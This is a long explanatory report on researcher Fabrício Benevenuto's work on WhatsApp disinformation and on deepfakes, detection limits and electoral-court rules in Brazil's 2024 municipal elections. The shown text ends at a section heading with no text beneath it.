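# Fabrício Benevenuto on generative AI, deepfakes and Brazil's 2024 municipal elections

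## Who is Fabrício Benevenuto, and what had he learned from earlier Brazilian elections?

Fabrício Benevenuto is a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG) in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, who studies social media. He has led Eleições sem Fake ("Elections without Fakes"), a UFMG project that built public tools for monitoring what circulates online during Brazilian elections. By Brazil's municipal elections in October 2024, campaigns had a new tool in generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in existing material. People can use it to make deepfakes, in which a person appears to say or do something they did not. Before studying this subject, Benevenuto had spent years measuring older and cruder falsehoods, many of them on WhatsApp.

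Brazilians choose their local governments every four years, midway between presidential elections. In 2024 voters in more than 5,500 municipalities elected a mayor and a council. The first round took place on 6 October, and cities with more than 200,000 voters held a run-off on 27 October if no candidate for mayor had won a majority. With so many contests at once, nobody can follow every candidate for mayor the way national newsrooms can follow the major candidates for president, so a false recording in a small town may never reach a fact-checker (a journalist who investigates circulating claims).

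The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, sets rules for all these elections and judges disputes under them. Congress passes the electoral laws, and before each election the TSE issues resolutions that explain how they apply, including what a campaign may put in an advertisement. A complaint about a candidate for mayor starts with a local electoral judge, goes on appeal to the state's regional electoral court, and can end at the TSE. The TSE also organises the voting, including the electronic machines, so it is often a target of false claims itself.

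### From spam to disinformation

Benevenuto earned his doctorate at UFMG in 2010, with a thesis that won the national prize for the year's best in computer science. He taught for two years at the Federal University of Ouro Preto and then joined UFMG. He describes himself on his homepage as an associate professor there.

In *Propagandas nas redes sociais e o problema da desinformação*, an essay for a Brazilian computing magazine, Benevenuto (2020) recalled that when he started, the Arab Spring of 2011 had persuaded many people that social networks served democracy. His students at Ouro Preto held long sessions on what else the networks might do, and they studied influential users, digital marketing and how information spreads. Security later became part of the research, first through spam and then through bots (accounts run by software), and by 2020 he worked almost entirely on online hate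 and disinformation. He wrote that the American election of 2016 ended the euphoria about social networks. He spent a sabbatical in 2017 at a Max Planck Institute in Germany, working out how advertisers could abuse Facebook's tools, and his group then built a system for auditing political advertising in Brazil.

Benevenuto's link to TikTok bears on how to read his opinions about platforms. His homepage lists him as a current member of the company's Safety Advisory Council, but the page is undated and its newest publications are from 2023. BrazilJS's *TikTok apresenta Conselho Consultivo de Segurança do Brasil*, also undated, names him among the founding members of the Brazilian council, which was to meet TikTok's regional managers every quarter and give them formal recommendations. TikTok (2024) counted nine regional councils that August, and in late 2025 the company told California's attorney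 general that it still consulted them. It is unclear whether Benevenuto sat on the Brazilian council during the 2024 campaign or sits on it now.

### What he expected of the 2018 campaign

Eight months before the presidential election of October 2018, Benevenuto answered questions by e-mail from Machado (2018) for IHU On-Line, a Brazilian web magazine. He believed Brazilian campaign committees would now exploit everything that had happened in the United States. He said social networks had become so good at influencing opinion that people had turned them into weapons of mass manipulation. He added that false news harms more than the people who believe it, because it also takes credibility away from well-founded news and leaves the impression that one can no longer believe anything.

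Much of the interview concerned bots. Benevenuto told Machado that his group had released 120 of them on Twitter as an experiment, each with different behaviour. After a month Twitter had caught 38, so about two thirds survived on a platform well equipped to find them. He explained that clumsy bots are easy to spot because they post without a break or faster than any human could, while more advanced ones imitate ordinary people. But Twitter played a small part in Brazilian politics in those years compared with WhatsApp, and fake accounts are a different problem from fake recordings.

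Benevenuto thought democracy could survive the age of fake news, but that it would take transparency and "severe laws" against false news. When Machado then asked about laws to regulate platforms, Benevenuto called them necessary but said that legislators must write them with care for freedom of expression. He saw a difficulty in giving a government authority over what people may say on social networks, since that authority can also restrain free speech.

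These two answers are in tension, because a severe law against false news needs somebody with the power to decide which news is false, and he was nervous about that power. He did not resolve this in the interview. It would also be a mistake to treat "severe laws" as his verdict on AI rules six years later, because in February 2018 he was talking about bots and false news stories.

### How WhatsApp Monitor worked

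That year, Benevenuto's group built a transparency tool. WhatsApp had about 120 million users in Brazil, and it encrypts messages end to end, so only the people in a conversation can read them. Researchers cannot sample it as they would Twitter. But the administrator of a WhatsApp group, which at the time could hold up to 256 people, can post an invitation link on the open web, and anyone who finds it can join. In 2018 political supporters did this routinely. Benevenuto told Poynter (2018), an American journalism institute, that there were groups for every politician in Brazil, including those without a chance of winning.

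For *(Mis)Information Dissemination in WhatsApp* (2019), Resende, Melo, Benevenuto and colleagues first searched Google, Twitter and Facebook for invitation links to WhatsApp groups. Their searches combined the address that all such links share with the names of politicians and parties and some words associated with political extremism. They found 3,444 links, of which 1,828 still worked, and removed unrelated groups by hand.

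The team then joined the groups using five phones, each with its own number. Benevenuto told Poynter in October 2018 that joining was the only step they did manually, but *WhatsApp Monitor* (Melo, Messias and colleagues, 2019), his group's technical description of the tool, gave a method for automating it. The procedure probably changed in between. The system downloaded each day's text, images, audio, video and links, along with the group, the time and a code number in place of the sender's phone number.

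Then came the step that made the tool useful. A post on Facebook or Twitter carries its own count of likes and shares, but a WhatsApp message carries nothing of the kind. If forty people post the same picture in forty groups, those are forty unconnected messages, and the software has to recognise them as one item. Melo and colleagues did this differently for each medium:

- For images they used a perceptual hash, a fingerprint computed from how the picture looks, so that copies can match even when their files differ slightly.
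- For audio and video they used a checksum, a code computed from the file's exact contents. Two files match only if they are identical. The group accepted this because people tend to forward recordings without changing them.
- For text they used the Jaccard index, the number of words two messages share divided by the number of different words in both together. If one message has 40 different words, another has 50, and 36 appear in both, the index is 36/54, or about 0.67.

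The system's weakness is that it relies on checksums to identify audio clips. If someone trims a second off a clip or saves it in another format, the system counts it as a new item, and the ranking understates how widely the clip has spread.

Finally, the system ranked everything by number of shares and put each day's list on a website. The ranking measured only popularity, so people still had to decide what was true. A journalist could pick a date, open an image, see how often it had appeared and in which groups, and run a Google search for other copies. The team gave logins only to journalists and researchers, and warned them about the bias in the data. During the 2018 elections, more than a hundred journalists had access, along with three fact-checking agencies that cited the monitor as a source.

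### What it could not see

The monitor had no access to private chats, whether between two people or in closed groups of relatives, colleagues and neighbours. This is a large gap. Resende and colleagues cite a BBC report that family groups accounted for 51% of the spread of false news on WhatsApp. The report dates from April 2018, before the campaign, so the exact figure should not carry much weight, but it suggests that much false news spread in the kind of chats the monitor missed.

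Even among public groups, the number of phones and their memory limited the team's coverage. During the 2018 campaign it followed 364 groups, about a fifth of the working links it had found. Those groups had 18,725 members, or roughly one in 6,400 Brazilian WhatsApp users. The members had also chosen to join a political group. Resende and colleagues said they knew of no way to assess how representative the sample was, since nobody outside the company knows how many groups exist.

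Benevenuto told Poynter he believed false content spread from one public group to another and then quickly into private chats, so he asked WhatsApp that October to temporarily limit forwarding. His account is plausible, but his data could support only the part about public groups. He inferred the spread into private chats.

### What the 2018 groups contained

Resende and colleagues collected two sets of messages in 2018. The first came from 141 groups during a national truck drivers' strike in May and June. The second, much larger set covered the first-round election campaign, from 16 August to 7 October, and contained 789,914 messages. Three quarters of these were plain text. The rest included 110,954 images, 73,310 videos and 14,488 audio messages, and the study concentrated on images because they were the most common type after text.

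To find the false ones, the team first gave 61 of the most shared images to Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency. Lupa judged that 47 of them made factual claims. Of these, 17 contained misinformation, 5 were true, and the other 25 were misleading or impossible to settle. The team then automatically searched Google for every image in the collection and flagged any that turned up on a fact-checker's website as false. This produced 70 images, only 2 of which were among Lupa's 17, so the combined list came to 85.

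Those 85 images were shared 1,168 times by 624 people and reached 157 groups, 44% of the total. These shares made up about 1% of all image posts, but that figure is better read as a minimum, because the automatic search had found only 2 of the 17 popular images that Lupa marked as false. That result is also hard to reconcile with the study's expectation that it had caught most of the misinformation.

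The most popular image of the period showed former president Dilma Rousseff beside a young Fidel Castro, though she was 11 when the original photograph of Castro was taken. Another showed former president Lula with the man who had stabbed the candidate Jair Bolsonaro. Both were conventional photo edits. In a separate count for the same campaign, reported by Poynter, Lupa checked the 50 images that appeared most often in 347 of the groups and found 8 completely false, 4 completely true, and 16 that were real but out of context. Real pictures used misleadingly were therefore twice as common as complete fakes, and no test for fabrication would have caught them.

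Resende and colleagues also found that people reshared the false images faster, with 60% of the gaps between consecutive shares under 100 minutes, compared with 40% for other images. And 35% of the false images appeared in the monitored groups before they appeared anywhere on the web, compared with 3% of the rest. They concluded that WhatsApp may have been a source of misinformation for the wider web. They may well be right, but a fact-checker's article that reproduces a false image is also a web page, so some of the images that seemed to spread from WhatsApp to the web may have reached it through a debunking.

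### From 2018 to the eve of the 2024 vote

The monitor brought Benevenuto closer to the electoral court. In June 2022 he signed the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Termo de Cooperação-TSE nº 52/2022* (2022) as coordinator of Eleições sem Fake. The public text is a draft with his electronic signature attached. Under its terms, UFMG would send the court alerts about false claims, regular reports (every two weeks if possible) and special reports in a crisis. It would also train court staff. Neither institution would pay the other, and the court would have no say over what the researchers wrote. The agreement had no fixed end date. It covered disinformation against the electoral process, meaning the courts, the voting machines and the conduct of the vote, so a forged recording of a mayoral candidate insulting voters would not obviously fall under it.

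Journalists and researchers used the first version of the monitor until December 2022. In the month of the municipal elections, Silva, Kansaon and colleagues presented a rebuilt system in *Monitor de WhatsApp 2.0*, a paper at a Brazilian database conference. Benevenuto was again a co-author. The new system followed more than 1,200 public political groups, over three times as many as in 2018, and updated in real time instead of once a day. Journalists could upload a suspicious file and look for messages that contained it. The software also transcribed audio and video, which made speech searchable, and scored messages for toxicity. Silva and colleagues describe no function that tests whether a voice or a face is real.

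## What did he fear from AI-generated audio, video and images, and how hard are they to detect?

It is hard to establish what Benevenuto feared from deepfakes before the 2024 vote. His homepage lists well over a hundred papers, the newest from 2023, and none has deepfakes, voice cloning or generative AI in its title. He may well have discussed the subject with journalists in 2023 or 2024, but no such interview has turned up. *Inteligência Artificial ameaça eleições por todo o mundo* (Campos Mello, 2024), a survey of the threat for the Brazilian news service Folhapress that February, quoted foreign specialists but not him. The warnings that follow are other people's, and he may not have shared them.

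### Before voice cloning

His group did study ordinary recordings and pictures. In 2020 it published "Analyzing the Use of Audio Messages in WhatsApp Groups" and a dataset of images that fact-checkers had examined during the Brazilian and Indian elections. Both predate cheap voice cloning (producing speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of them). In 2018, faking a damaging recording of a mayor required a good impressionist or enough of the mayor's real speech to splice together.

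Even so, misused genuine photos outnumbered complete fabrications in the WhatsApp groups of 2018, which is a reason to doubt that deepfakes change very much. If a real photo with a misleading caption already fools people, a forger gains little from better technology. The case for worrying about generative AI is strongest for faked speech, such as a candidate confessing to something in his own voice, which can't be faked with a caption.

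### The mayor who insulted teachers

In early 2024, the standard example of a deepfake in Brazil was an audio file in which a mayor seemed to insult the teachers of his own municipality. Somebody had cloned his voice, and the file spread on social media. Authorities were investigating similar cases in two other states, according to *Brazil seeks to curb AI deepfakes as key elections loom*, a story by the news agency AFP that Briefly republished.

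AFP did not name the mayor, but judging by the date and the method, he was probably the mayor of Manaus, the capital of Amazonas state. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Targets Manaus Mayor in Election Defamation Case* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, collects press reports from 22 December 2023 that federal police were looking into a fake recording of his voice.

Whoever faked the recording chose its subject well. Teachers are a large group of voters in any Brazilian town, many of them work for the municipality, and it is easy to believe that a mayor would complain about them in private. People don't expect a video of a private remark, so the forger only had to imitate the mayor's voice convincingly.

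Cloning a voice was already easy. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, told Campos Mello that three seconds of somebody's speech were enough for a convincing clone. Any local politician who has spoken on the radio or posted a video has made that much speech public. Subscriptions to services that produced synthetic video or audio (material that digital technology has created or altered) started at about $5 a month. Colman also said that audio was the type of synthetic content most likely to fool people. He sells detection, so he has an interest in the threat sounding serious, but this claim is plausible because a viewer can look for deformed hands or odd shadows in a fake picture, while a listener has only the sound, often through a phone's small speaker.

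Speed was the other worry. Before Chicago's mayoral election in February 2023, a new account on X posted a fake video of the candidate Paul Vallas appearing to shrug off police killings. The platform removed it soon after his campaign complained, but people had already shared it thousands of times. In Slovakia that September, a fake recording of the party leader Michal Šimečka discussing how to buy votes circulated in the last days before a parliamentary election. AFP's fact-checkers judged it false, and Facebook labelled it but left it up. Vallas and Šimečka's party both lost. Campos Mello presents these cases as a warning, and they show how little time a campaign has to respond, but she offers no evidence that either fake decided the result.

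A small Brazilian town has less protection than Chicago. It may have no newspaper with the staff to investigate a recording, and a clip shared in private WhatsApp chats has no public page for a platform to label or an opponent to watch. WhatsApp Monitor also had no access to those chats.

### How detection software works

A typical voice-cloning program reduces a sample of speech to a set of numbers that describe the voice. It then takes a typed sentence, predicts how much energy the sound should have at each frequency from moment to moment, and turns that prediction into a sound wave. This process can leave traces, such as pitch that varies too smoothly, errors in the highest frequencies, or a background that goes completely silent between words. Image generators leave different traces, such as faint repeating patterns among neighbouring pixels, and their pictures lack the noise that a camera's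 sensor adds to a real photo.

Developers usually build a detector by training a neural network on many recordings labelled genuine or fake, rather than by programming it to look for each of these traces. The network gives each new clip a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the software will call a clip fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also produces more false positives, which are genuine recordings labelled as fake. If the scores of real and fake clips overlap, as they usually do outside the laboratory, no threshold can catch every fake without also producing false positives.

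Compression makes the overlap worse. Messaging apps shrink recordings and pictures to send them quickly, discarding detail that people barely notice but that often contains the traces of synthesis. Compression also adds distortions to genuine recordings that a detector can mistake for signs of AI. A forger can also play the fake through a loudspeaker and record it on a second phone, so that the sound of a real room masks the original traces.

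Short clips contain less evidence. Suppose a detector scores each second of speech and averages the scores. If the errors were independent, the random error in the average would shrink with the square root of the clip's length, so a 4-second clip would have three times the error of a 36-second one. Extra length helps less than this because the same voice and microphone run through the whole clip, so the errors aren't fully independent. Averaging also works poorly on a recording that is mostly real, with one sentence replaced.

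A detector trained on the flaws of last year's voice-cloning programs may miss fakes made with a new one. Forgers can also run a clip through a public detector and keep adjusting it until it passes.

Many of the best-known collections of fake speech were built from English recordings. A detector trained on them has had little exposure to the nasal vowels and regional accents of Brazilian Portuguese, and may mistake them for flaws in the synthesis. A high score on an English test is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on Brazilian voice messages.

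People can also listen for signs of AI-generated audio, and Campos Mello listed some for her readers, among them pauses of identical length, strange pronunciation, and a lack of breaths or room noise. She warned that such techniques could soon be obsolete, and recommended using several detection programs along with a human who looks at the context.

A fact-check in the newspaper O Popular used both kinds of evidence on a recording that imitated Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, promising to ban certain phrases used by evangelical Christians. Pedro Burgos, an AI consultant, pointed out that the voice did not always mark the ends of sentences, a common fault in audio generators. Journalists from Comprova, a Brazilian fact-checking coalition, also searched for news reports of the justice saying anything of the kind and found none. The search is the stronger evidence here, because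 newspapers would have reported a public threat against evangelicals by such a famous judge. A search would have helped the mayor much less, since newspapers don't usually report what a mayor says in a meeting.

### Why a good detector still raises false alarms

Even a highly accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it flags something as fake. A hypothetical example is a set of 10,000 audio clips from WhatsApp groups, 100 of them fake, and a detector that is right 95% of the time on both real and fake clips.

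| | Detector says "fake" | Detector says "genuine" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake clips | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine clips | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The software raises 590 alarms, and only 95 of them, about 16%, are correct. Genuine clips outnumber fakes by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the genuine ones produces more alarms than all the fakes do. For even half the alarms to be correct, the software would have to mislabel fewer than 1% of genuine clips while still catching 95 of the fakes.

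The example is realistic in size, since Benevenuto's group collected even more audio messages than this in the 2018 campaign. A team that ran such a detector on everything it collected would spend most of its time checking recordings that had been wrongly flagged.

Running a second detector helps, but how much depends on whether the two make the same mistakes, which is hard to know. If their mistakes were independent, looking only at clips that both called fake would be a great improvement, leaving the team with about 90 fakes and 25 false alarms. In practice, both are likely to misjudge the same noisy, compressed clips, so the result would be worse.

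The same software is much more useful to a fact-checker who receives clips that people already suspect are fake. If 100 out of 200 such clips are fake, the detector will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 5 real ones. A detector can therefore help fact-checkers and still be a bad basis for automatically removing posts from a whole platform.

### Looking for deepfakes in 2024

Someone has to find a suspicious clip before it can be tested. DFRLab's *The challenges of identifying deepfakes ahead of the 2024 Brazil election* (2024) describes a search for electoral deepfakes by the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and NetLab, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. The two labs tested several search methods between 1 June and 15 August 2024, before the official campaign, but did not measure the accuracy of any detection software.

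The researchers began with 815 official profiles of people preparing to run for mayor in the state capitals, which had published 58,271 threads. A search for "deepfake" and its variant spelling found one deepfake, an obviously fake video of President Lula running away from a group of men. The politician who posted it had said it was a deepfake. A search for "artificial intelligence" found 45 more posts, most of them news or proposals for using AI in city government. Only one pointed to a possible deception. In it, Antonio Furlan, a candidate in Macapá, told his followers that somebody was circulating audio clips that imitated his voice.

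The team followed 1,588 public political groups and channels on WhatsApp and 854 groups on Telegram. It searched their messages for "deepfake" and then for phrases such as "made by AI", and found no electoral deepfakes. Some of the matching messages were about other countries, and in some, users wrongly called genuine content a deepfake.

This search could have missed deepfakes because it depends on somebody in the group writing that the clip is fake, and people who believe a recording have no reason to write that. It is therefore less likely to find convincing fakes, a problem DFRLab acknowledges. In its last test, DFRLab set up Google Alerts, which send a notice when chosen words appear on news sites and blogs, and found reports of sixteen deepfakes in nine states. Most had reportedly circulated in WhatsApp groups.

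Two of the sixteen came to light on the same day in August, both in small municipalities. In Igarapé do Meio, in Maranhão, somebody had altered a real television report about financial crimes in three other towns so that it accused the local government of fraud in the schools. In Mirassol, in São Paulo state, a video used an imitation of Lula's voice to invite people to an event for a candidate from a different party. A search of candidates' profiles in the state capitals could not have found either.

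Google Alerts worked best, but they could only find deepfakes that a journalist or blogger had already written about, so the count of sixteen depends on how much publicity deepfakes received as well as how many there were. The team also tried Meta's public ad library, where political advertisers had to disclose realistic AI content, but could not search it for ads with that label.

*AI in the 2024 brazilian elections* (2024), a study by the digital-rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil, also found that the use of AI was hard to identify during the first round, especially in audio messages on messaging apps. The rebuilt WhatsApp Monitor could help a journalist trace a suspicious file, but the journalist still had to get the file from somebody and then work out whether it was real.

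### Detection by 2026

ITS Rio, a Brazilian technology institute, wrote in a guide for the 2026 election that journalists and public authorities could still check AI-generated audio, video and images in 2024, but that the technology had advanced enormously since then.

A study by the fact-checking agency Lupa and FAAP, a university in São Paulo, suggests that AI-generated content was still hard to detect in 2026. It identified at least 40 AI-generated political videos and images that went viral in Brazil between February and June that year. OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026), a short AI-written summary, adds that detection tools frequently failed to identify them.

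The summary gives no failure rate, only the word "frequently", and does not name the tools. Forty viral items are also a small and unusual sample, but these are the fakes that matter most because large numbers of Brazilians saw them, in whatever quality the platforms delivered. The finding covers only videos and images. Cloned voices in private chats, which worried people most in 2024, would be harder for such a study to collect.

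### When a politician calls a real recording fake

Once everybody knows that voices are easy to clone, a politician caught on tape can claim that the recording is fake. Campos Mello called these claims "fake deepfakes" and expected many politicians to make them. Her example was Donald Trump, who in December 2023 accused the Lincoln Project, a group of Republicans who oppose him, of using AI in a television advertisement to make him look bad. The advertisement showed him struggling to pronounce "anonymous" and calling the Californian town of Paradise "Pleasure". He had made both mistakes in public, and the press had covered them widely.

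That record made Trump's claim easy to refute. If a genuine recording of a Brazilian mayor insulting someone in a closed meeting reached WhatsApp, the mayor could deny it much more easily. The only evidence might be that one recording, from a source who does not want to come forward, and the memories of the people in the room.

Unreliable detectors also help a politician dismiss a genuine recording as fake. In the illustration above, the software labels 495 genuine recordings as fake, and any politician who appears in one can publish the result. He can also try several programs and show only the result that supports his claim. DFRLab warned in October 2024 that candidates could exploit such errors to avoid accountability.

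Benevenuto said in 2018 that false news also discredits true news. He was not talking about cloned voices, but the point applies to them. A voter who has heard about the mayor and the teachers has some reason to doubt the next recording, even if it is real.

This also affects how far to trust the sixteen cases from 2024. In most of them, according to press reports, the victims had identified the deepfake. They would know best what they had said, and in nine cases the victims went to court, which would be risky if the recording were genuine. But a guilty politician would issue the same denial. To tell a true denial from a false one, an investigator would want the original file, the phone that recorded it and a witness, but a clip forwarded through a dozen WhatsApp groups usually comes with none of these.

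## What did the electoral court require in 2024, and what did he want platforms and regulators to do?

Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, had to regulate AI in campaigns before reliable detectors were available. Its *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024*, which amended the court's 2019 rules on campaign advertising, required campaigns to disclose their use of AI and banned deepfakes altogether. Benevenuto may have commented on the resolution at the time, but no comment has turned up. His proposals for platforms and regulators come from work he published between 2018 and 2020 and from a chapter he co-wrote after the resolution.

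### Labels, and a ban on deepfakes

The duty to label covers AI-generated images and sounds in any form of electoral advertising. Whoever is responsible for the advertisement must state explicitly and prominently that the content is artificial or altered, and must name the technology used. Audio must open with this notice. A still image needs a visible label and a mention in the audio description for blind people. A video must meet the requirements for both audio and still images, and a leaflet needs a label on every page where AI content appears.

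Campaigns do not have to label improvements to picture or sound quality, logos, or the short stings that open a broadcast. Customary marketing devices are also exempt, such as a montage in which a candidate and a supporter seem to pose for the same photo. This last exception is odd, because the montage is meant to suggest that the two really stood together, which might matter a good deal to a voter in a small town if the supporter is the governor.

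Chatbots and avatars are legal if labeled, but they must not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. For example, a campaign's chatbot can explain the candidate's plans for the buses if it does not pretend to be her.

The TSE banned the use of deepfakes to help or harm a candidate, even if they were labelled or the person depicted had given permission. It defined deepfakes as audio or video digitally generated or manipulated to create, replace or alter the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person.

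This is broader than the ordinary meaning of the word because nobody has to be deceived, but narrower because it leaves out still pictures. A fake photo of a candidate taking a bribe comes under a separate ban on fabricated content that spreads notoriously untrue or decontextualised facts. The complainant has to show that the photo could damage the fairness of the contest or the integrity of the election.

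The resolution classes a violation of either ban as abuse of political power and misuse of the media. A candidate can lose their registration for this or, once elected, their office. The resolution also calls for an investigation under the article of the Electoral Code that makes it a crime to spread untrue facts about candidates. A judge can also order the content removed and impose a fine. If the only offence is a missing label, the immediate consequence is removal.

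### Three invented cases

If a council candidate has AI write and sing a jingle, and the recording opens with the required notice, the jingle is probably legal. But a strict reader could say that the singer is a fictitious person whose voice the software created, which would make the jingle a deepfake. The electoral-law specialists Coura, Liz and Gomes object to this kind of inconsistency in their undated article *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*. They argue that the court's distinction between AI content and deepfakes no longer works, because generative AI can now create from nothing what once required a base video to manipulate. A jingle that imitates a famous singer is illegal even if the singer agreed. If the tune belongs to somebody else, that composer can have the jingle stopped without proving harm.

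The resolution bans a candidate for mayor from using a clone of her own voice to greet every voter by name, even if she authorises and labels it. According to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 7ª Reunião, Extraordinária, da Comissão de Defesa da Democracia* (2024), the record of a Senate hearing on 12 June, Estela Aranha of the UN's advisory body on AI described unlabelled messages of this sort in India's election and said they created a false sense of intimacy. The ban has no exception for a candidate who has lost her voice to illness and wants to campaign with a copy of it. Its advantage is simplicity, since a local judge only has to establish that the voice is synthetic and serves a candidacy, and doesn't have to decide whether it misled anyone.

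Finally, suppose an audio clip of the mayor's cloned voice insulting teachers appears in WhatsApp groups a week before the vote, and nobody knows who made it. The clip is illegal under any reading of the rule, but this is the case where the rule helps least. The heaviest penalty, loss of candidacy, cannot be applied unless someone can connect the file to a rival candidate. WhatsApp cannot read the messages, and although a judge can order Instagram to take down a particular post, copies in family chats have no URL to cite in an order.

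Senator Teresa Leitão told the hearing that during her last campaign, somebody had altered a voice to sound like hers and used it to invite people to an event for a candidate she opposed.

### What the platforms had to do

The TSE also required platforms to act against notoriously untrue or seriously decontextualised claims that could harm the integrity of the electoral process. To do this, they had to provide channels for complaints, improve their recommendation systems and assess in every election year how their services affected the vote. When a platform detected such a claim, or a user reported one, it had to cut off access to it immediately, without waiting for a judge.

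The next article makes platforms jointly liable, in civil and administrative law, if they fail to immediately remove certain material during the election period, including hate speech, anti-democratic acts and synthetic content that lacks the required label. It covers a recording of a mayor insulting teachers, even though the recording may not qualify as an attack on the electoral process.

This was a big change because under the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove it. The companies had opposed the change when it appeared in the draft. At the TSE's public hearing, they insisted that candidates and parties, not companies, were responsible for identifying the use of AI, as Campos Mello reported that February.

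It makes sense for campaigns to label their own AI-generated advertisements, because they know how the advertisements were made, while platforms have to rely on detectors that make many mistakes. But the main worry is people who do things like clone a mayor's voice, and they will not label what they make.

In June the companies described their measures to the Senado Federal. Since March, YouTube had required creators to disclose realistic AI content. TikTok had a similar label, which 37 million creators had used. Since May it had also detected the digital marks that other companies' AI tools leave in images and videos, and it planned to add audio soon. X said it labelled manipulated media that a reliable source had reported. Meta detected such marks too, but its representative, Mag Kang, acknowledged that they are sometimes unreadable and that malicious users can remove them. She discussed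 Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but not WhatsApp, which Meta also owns.

So the companies could do little against a competent forger, because they depended on the creator being honest, on nobody having removed the mark, or on someone else reporting the content.

### What Benevenuto learned from Facebook advertisements

Benevenuto had encountered the problem of self-declaration years earlier, in paid advertising. In April 2018, he and two law professors published an opinion article in the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo, "Fake news e a crônica do caixa 2 anunciado". *Caixa dois* is the Brazilian term for off-the-books campaign money. Benevenuto recalled in his 2020 essay for Computação Brasil that they had predicted such money would pay for Facebook advertisements in the 2018 election if nobody acted.

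Only candidates and parties could legally buy political advertising during the campaign, but Facebook's tools let any voter buy it. Facebook also showed each advertisement only to the people its buyer had selected. Benevenuto wrote that the courts are reactive and have always relied on candidates to report their rivals' offences, but candidates cannot report advertisements they never see.

His group collected the advertisements through a browser plug-in, which volunteers installed to send the group the advertisements Facebook showed them. More than 2,000 people took part after the BBC covered the project. He admitted that the sample was small and biased. Facebook first told the BBC that it would not have its own public database ready for Brazil's 2018 election, then launched one in time. Benevenuto believed that his group's publicity had put pressure on the company. This is plausible, though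 Facebook was under pressure in several countries by then.

He welcomed the database but saw a major gap in it: it included an advertisement only if the buyer declared it political, which a malicious campaign would not do. After the election, his group used the declared advertisements to train a neural network to recognise political advertising. When they ran it on the volunteers' collection, they found several election advertisements that were missing from Facebook's database and lacked the taxpayer number required by law. This work became the Facebook Ads Monitor, which the group presented in 2020 with open-source code.

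He was writing about money, but his argument also applies directly to AI and the platforms' position in 2024. If only the advertiser can say that an ad is political or a voice is synthetic, the label will be missing from the cases that matter most.

His solution is harder to apply to voice clones than to political advertisements. A political advertisement usually names a candidate or party, so software can recognise it from its content, but a good voice clone contains nothing so obvious. The platform also has the buyer's account and payment details for an advertisement, but has neither for a forwarded voice message.

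The TSE's rules on advertising matched much of what Benevenuto had wanted. Resolution 23.732 required platforms that sell political promotion to keep a public archive, updated in real time, with the content, cost, buyer and target audience of each advertisement. Platforms had to let researchers search it by keyword and download data automatically. The court also defined political content by its subject, regardless of how the platform classified it, which partly closes the gap Benevenuto had found. Nothing suggests that he influenced the wording.

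Deputy Jilmar Tatto told the Senado Federal that Google decided not to sell political advertising for the 2024 election because of the court's restrictions. A company that leaves the market has no advertisements to disclose, and candidates lose a legal way to reach voters.

### Slowing down WhatsApp

Benevenuto's main request for private messaging, made in October 2018, was that WhatsApp temporarily limit forwarding. In January 2019, the company cut the number of chats a user could forward a message to at once from 20 to five, worldwide. In the December 2019 conference paper *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, his group studied whether such limits work.

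The researchers studied how messages spread using a model designed for infectious diseases and data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They found that forwarding limits could delay a message considerably but could not stop one that people were very eager to share.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose every group has 100 members, 2% of them forward a recording, and each sends it to as many new groups as WhatsApp allows. With a limit of 20, each group passes the recording to 40 others, and it reaches 1,600 new groups in the second round. With a limit of five, each group passes it to 10 others, and it reaches 1,000 new groups in the third round. The lower limit therefore delays the spread by about one round. At a limit of five, the recording would die out only if fewer than one member in 500 forwarded it.

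In practice, groups overlap, so messages spread more slowly than this. A delay can still be useful in an election, because a fake that takes three more days to reach most voters may arrive after the vote or the denial.

Forwarding limits also avoid two of the usual objections, because WhatsApp can impose them without reading anyone's messages and nobody has to decide what is true. However, they slow down the mayor's denial as much as the fake.

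### The chapter written after the rule

Benevenuto makes his broadest set of proposals in *O Combate à Desinformação nas Plataformas Digitais* (Reis, Melo and colleagues), a chapter he wrote with three former colleagues from Eleições sem Fake. The chapter is undated, but it cites an article from August 2024 and mentions the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, so they probably finished it in 2025. It therefore can't be evidence of what he thought before the vote. Its biographical note still lists him as a member of TikTok's safety advisory council.

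Reis and colleagues want researchers to have access to platforms' data to audit what goes viral and how algorithms promote content. They want clear rules, backed by inspections and sanctions so that platforms take their responsibilities seriously. These rules could include transparency for political advertising, labels on false content and a ban on fake profiles. They also recommend teaching people to judge what they see online. They mention deepfakes only briefly, as one of the formats that automatic detection has to handle.

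One of their more concrete suggestions is C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a file came from. A camera or editing program that supports it attaches a record of how it made or changed the file, along with a checksum, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody has altered the file since, the checksum no longer matches.

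C2PA is better at proving that a recording is genuine than at proving that one is fake. A forger can use software that attaches no record, or strip the record out, and most genuine recordings don't have one either. C2PA would help a mayor whose office signs its official videos, but it would do little against an unsigned voice message, because voters expect voice messages to be unsigned.

The chapter's proposals are harder to reconcile with free expression. Reis and colleagues say that designers of detection systems must consider privacy, free speech and algorithmic bias, and should make the systems' results explainable. They also want penalties for platforms that break the rules. But a platform that is penalized for leaving a fake online, and not for deleting a genuine recording, has an incentive to delete anything that looks doubtful, which would often include a real recording of a corrupt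 mayor. Reis and colleagues recommend that governments, experts and civil society design the rules together, but they don't settle who should decide what is false, a question that had already troubled Benevenuto in 2018.

### Thousands of contests at once

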